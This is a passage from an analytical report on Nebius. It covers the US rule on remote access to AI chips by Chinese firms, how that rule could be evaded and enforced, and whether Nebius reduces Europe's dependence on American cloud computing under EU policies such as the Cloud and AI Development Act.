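Supporters argue that chip rental made the limits on shipments largely pointless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on owned chips, so requiring a license only for owned chips makes little sense.

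There is good evidence that the practice was widespread. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. In early November, before the rule, Nvidia told cloud partners that at least 51% of their services had to go to companies without ties to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). Nvidia probably set this limit because some partners were providing about half or more of their services to companies with ties to China.

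The losses since the rule give a rough idea of scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. If all of that business were B300 rental at the price above, it would pay for about 200,000 chips for one year or 40,000 for five. The investment bank Jefferies estimates the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Both figures may include business that stopped because of the licenses for the five countries or because suppliers were cautious, and neither shows what share of Chinese labs' computing came from abroad.

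Chinese companies also have restricted chips in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware ended up there. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. The estimate supports the view that Chinese labs badly want these chips, but it also means that they would still have a great deal of computing power if rental ended.

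### The case against the rule

Critics have a reasonable legal complaint, because BIS advised for more than 15 years that cloud access was not subject to its rules. Parekh argues that Washington largely chose the system it is now dismantling. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". BIS's legal case seems stronger for new chips, whose shipment abroad is plainly an export, than for chips that were installed years ago and have only changed users. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access and remove much of this doubt.

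Enforcement is another concern, because BIS has to follow ownership chains and rental contracts in many countries and can't switch off a GPU in Finland. BIS also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an agency that will have to interpret and enforce it.

But BIS has strong leverage over any company that needs more chips. Nebius's expansion plans depend on Nvidia hardware, so losing its supply would hurt it far more than losing a Chinese customer. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing CNBC, that companies selling Nvidia chips have told independent GPU clouds that they will not supply any that rent capacity to Chinese companies. Faisal adds, citing The Information, that Nvidia now asks these clouds for customer lists before it allocates chips.

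These private limits are stricter than the law. A Chinese startup that wants 50 GPUs is well below the threshold, but a provider might turn it away to protect its own supply. Critics see such refusals as one harm of a vague standard backed by severe penalties. Other buyers may benefit, though. Since the rule took effect, thousands of B300s have gone up for sale, Asian data centers are looking for American customers, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month.

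### Hidden users and other suppliers

For the rule to work, providers must first be able to identify the real user. Nebius can require corporate records from anyone who wants 200 B300s, and these should reveal an ordinary subsidiary of a Chinese company. They are less likely to reveal a front company that has no formal Chinese parent and passes its access on. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly had $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, let some of them reach China. If Nvidia and its suppliers could miss diversion by a buyer that large, a cloud provider could easily miss it by a customer that spends $13 million a year.

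A customer can also stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. Slow connections between sites would hamper training but not inference, because each site can answer users separately. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run their models abroad. The rule may therefore change where these labs train without ending their use of American chips overseas.

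The other uncertainty is whether competitors outside US reach would serve the customers that Nebius and others refuse. A cloud in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur that uses Nvidia chips is under the same rule as Nebius, so a competitor could avoid the rule only by using chips made without controlled US technology. Huawei is the obvious Chinese supplier, but BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend chips could violate US export law, which should deter any cloud that also wants to buy from Nvidia.

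A foreign competitor is therefore unlikely to fill the gap soon. Chinese labs are more likely to turn to domestic chips, smuggled Nvidia chips and front companies. Using domestic chips reduces their dependence on the United States over time, which is the critics' best argument. Smuggling and front companies are harder to monitor than open rental. On present evidence, the rule will probably make large training runs slower and more expensive for Chinese labs, mainly because big providers need continued access to Nvidia. It will have much less effect on small providers that already own their chips and don't plan to buy more.

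## Does Nebius make Europe less dependent on American computing?

Three hyperscalers from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law that aims to raise that share. Nebius has its head office in Amsterdam and competes with the hyperscalers, but its GPUs and its biggest customers are American.

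Cloud sovereignty is the degree to which a state or its firms control the computing they rely on, free of foreign law, owners and suppliers. It depends on where the machines are, where the operator is headquartered and who owns it, which governments can make it disclose data or stop a service, where its chips and software come from, and who uses the capacity. A company can do well on some of these and badly on others.

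### Where the data centers are

The table sorts Nebius's main European and American sites by stage. The figures are planned totals, so a site under construction may have much less power connected today.

| Stage | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Mäntsälä, Finland (75 MW after expansion); a cluster in Paris | Kansas City, Missouri (5 MW at launch) |
| Under construction | Béthune, France (about 180–260 MW) | Vineland, New Jersey (300 MW, first stages open) |
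| Contracted or planned | Hüüru, Estonia (22 MW); Wales; a new site in Finland | Independence, Missouri (gigawatt scale); Birmingham, Alabama |

The range for Béthune is an estimate based on the project's cost. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) puts the total investment at €8 billion and the opening at the end of 2026. A fully equipped AI data center costs very roughly $35–50 million per megawatt, so €8 billion (about $9 billion) would pay for 180–260 megawatts. The Estonian and Welsh capacity is rented space in other companies' data centers, according to ServerNews' *Nebius наращивает мощности в Европе* (2026).

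A significant share of the capacity Nebius runs today is in Europe, but its largest planned sites are in the United States. The campus in Independence alone would probably be bigger than all the European sites combined. Nebius may add more in Europe. Alexis Dahan, who runs its business in southern Europe, says in El Español's *Alexis Dahan (Nebius): "Detesto el término 'neocloud'"* (2026) that he expects new data centers in Spain, though regulation could change the timing.

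### Owners and the reach of US law

Nebius's parent company is Dutch, and no foreign company is known to control it. Volozh, the founder and chief executive, had an economic interest of around 11% in 2026, and his voting power is greater because his shares carry extra votes. He lives in Israel and is a citizen of Israel and Malta, and therefore of the EU. Nvidia owns a minority stake. The Nasdaq listing puts Nebius under US securities law and gives it many American shareholders, but the listing does not give US authorities access to customers' data.

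The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, could give US authorities access to data that Nebius holds. With a valid order, they can require a cloud provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in another country. Nebius runs data centers in the United States and signs some customers through an American company, so US courts almost certainly have jurisdiction over part of the group.

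It is less clear whether an order could reach data in Finland. If the order went to the American subsidiary, its reach would depend on whether that company controlled the data, for example because its engineers could log in to the Finnish servers. A US court might also decide that the Dutch parent does enough business in the United States to receive an order itself. Nebius could object that complying would break EU data protection law, but it might not win.

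Microsoft has a weaker defense, because its American parent controls its European subsidiaries. Nebius is therefore less exposed than a US hyperscaler, but more exposed than a cloud company that operates only in Europe. Each new American site probably increases its exposure a little.

### The Russian past

The EU sanctioned Volozh in June 2022 as a leading businessperson in sectors that provided substantial revenue to the Russian government. It also cited the Russian state-owned banks among Yandex's shareholders and allegations that Yandex's search engine promoted state narratives. Volozh resigned from Yandex, and in August 2023 he publicly condemned the invasion of Ukraine. He later said he had waited because he first had to relocate 1,000 employees who wanted to leave Russia.

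Some experts had considered the case against Volozh weak; the economist Anders Åslund called the EU's reasons "poor and dubious". The EU lifted its sanctions on him in March 2024, and the United States and Britain had never imposed any. In July 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian businesses for $5.4 billion. Volozh finished giving up his Russian citizenship in February 2026.

The sale ended Russian ownership, but Nebius kept many former Yandex employees. A security agency could reasonably want to vet staff with close ties to Russia and audit any code that Nebius inherited. No European or American official appears to have publicly raised a security concern about Nebius since the sale, though the end of sanctions on its founder did not amount to a security review of the company.

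### Chips, software and customers

Nebius depends on the United States most for chips, because US export law covers its Nvidia GPUs even in Europe. It depends less on the United States for software, because it writes its own cloud platform, but that platform still runs on Nvidia's drivers and programming tools.

Nebius's customers also weaken the sovereignty argument, because a GPU that Meta rents in Finland is not available to a European company or ministry. The GPU still brings investment and skilled jobs, and Finnish authorities can physically reach it.

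| Part of cloud sovereignty | Nebius's score | Against a US hyperscaler's European sites |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mixed: large sites in Europe, larger plans in the US | About the same |
| Headquarters | Strong: Amsterdam | Better |
| Ownership | Fairly strong: no known foreign parent, many US shareholders | Better |
| Law | Mixed: Dutch parent, but US subsidiaries and sites | Somewhat better |
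| Chips | Weak: Nvidia | No better |
| Software | Mixed: own cloud platform on Nvidia's tools | Better |
| Users | Weak: mostly American by contract value | Probably no better |

### What EU policy rewards

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on June 3, 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have an equal say over it, according to Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. They have not adopted it. On November 11, members of Parliament were still setting out what they wanted from it, Euronews reported in *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The act would apply a year after entering into force, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

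CADA would set four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

- Level 1 requires a provider established in the EU that keeps its machines and customer data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. Nebius's EU sites could probably qualify, but the Welsh one generally could not.
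- Level 2 adds an independent audit and requires staff and technical support to be in the EU. A European company with foreign subsidiaries must also separate itself from them effectively, so Nebius would have to wall off its European service from its American and Israeli operations.
- Level 3 generally rules out control by a foreign state or company, and staff must be EU citizens. Ownership may not be an obstacle for Nebius, depending on how regulators treat Volozh's shares. The citizenship rule could be, since so many employees came from Yandex.
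- Level 4 also requires control over all software components, with no foreign country in effective control of their development, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. This would seem to exclude any service that needs Nvidia's drivers.

The origin of the chips does not count at any level, because the annexes exclude hardware. Buyers of innovative cloud services would have to give some credit for European hardware, but that credit could not decide the award.

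Levels 3 and 4, which generally exclude American-controlled providers, would cover only a small part of the market. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) puts about 70% of public sector activities at level 1. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* estimates that about a fifth of workloads would need level 2, where a US provider may have to ring-fence its European operations. That leaves roughly 10% for levels 3 and 4. Nebius would compete for the other 90% with American clouds that could also qualify.

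The Commission already has a separate tool for its own purchases, the Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025. It scores providers on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, technology and supply chain. Unlike CADA, it covers where hardware comes from, so a provider can lose points for using Nvidia chips. In April 2026, the Commission used it to award cloud contracts to groups led by Post Telecom, StackIT, Scaleway and Proximus. Nebius was not among the winners.

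The AI gigafactories program is a better fit for Nebius's business. It would support up to seven very large computing hubs at a cost of about €30 billion, most of which is not yet guaranteed, according to The Next Web's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing body, would join several member states in buying computing time from the winning bidders. It opened the call for tenders on July 30 and later extended the November 12 deadline. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists two deadlines, December 3, 2026 and February 4, 2027.

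Nebius has not publicly announced a gigafactory bid, though it could be part of a consortium that has not named its members. There is no sign that EuroHPC has excluded it. The program's rules allow limits on companies from non-participating countries, but Nebius is headquartered in the Netherlands, which takes part, so the location of its headquarters should not bar it. No provider can have qualified under CADA yet.

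### Three views of what Europe needs

Nebius presents itself as a specialist that can compete with the hyperscalers, and Dahan rejects the word "neocloud" in favor of "AI cloud". Supporters can argue that Europe has many companies that rent out ordinary servers but few that can design and run clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. With Nebius, that expertise and the profits from it belong to a European company. According to *Nebius introduces business model to scale AI cloud globally through infrastructure partnerships* (2026), its partnership model is also open to national AI projects, so a country could own the machines and rely on Nebius, a Dutch company, to run the cloud on them.

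Others want stricter tests of ownership. In a letter about the gigafactories, the advocacy group EAIF (2026) urged EuroHPC to apply its limits on foreign companies "rigorously". In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, the European cloud trade body CISPE objects that CADA would let a European reseller include services from a foreign-controlled company in an offering at levels 2 to 4. Warso and Irion want the act to cover critical hardware as well, because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. On this view, a European operator only partly reduces dependence if one American supplier can stop its growth. The Commission partly agrees, since CADA's research goals include AI servers with chips designed and made in the EU.

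The third position is that access to the best computing matters most. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large American technology companies. The group has an interest in keeping the European market open, but its argument has merit. A European lab that has to train on slower or more expensive chips may lose to foreign competitors, and Europe would then depend on foreign models as well as foreign clouds.

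The Commission accepts some of this reasoning in practice. It has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that gigafactory consortia can get hardware, according to *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. No European chip can yet replace Nvidia's for frontier training, so insisting on European chips now would mean going without frontier-scale compute.

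### What a European operator changes

The three sides disagree mainly about which kind of dependence is most dangerous. Two hypothetical cases show where a European operator would help.

Suppose the United States sanctioned a European public agency that rents GPUs in Finland. If the agency used Microsoft, Microsoft would have to stop serving it. Nebius's Dutch parent would have more legal freedom to continue, but its American subsidiaries and staff could not take part. The US government could also threaten Nebius's chip supply or sanction the company for helping. Nebius would probably stop serving the agency under that pressure, because it depends so much on American suppliers and customers.

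If the United States stopped licensing new AI chips for Europe, the GPUs already in Mäntsälä and Béthune would keep working, and Nebius has the staff and software to run them without an American cloud company. The GPUs would gradually fall behind newer chips, and repairs and software updates would become harder to get. European customers might still have a few years of useful computing in which to find another supplier or wait for a political settlement. Europe's main leverage would be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC needs to make advanced chips.

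A European operator using American chips therefore reduces dependence on American cloud companies and gives some protection against a cutoff, but it does almost nothing to reduce dependence on American chips. Nebius is a useful alternative now for anyone whose main worry is American access to data or a hyperscaler's prices and terms. It does very little to reduce Washington's power to limit how much computing Europe can have.

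So far even the first benefit is small, because so much of the capacity goes to Microsoft and Meta. It would grow if European customers used a larger share of the capacity at the Finnish and French sites, and if Nebius kept control of those sites separate from its American business. CADA's level 2 would give Nebius a reason to separate them, at least for services it sells to governments.
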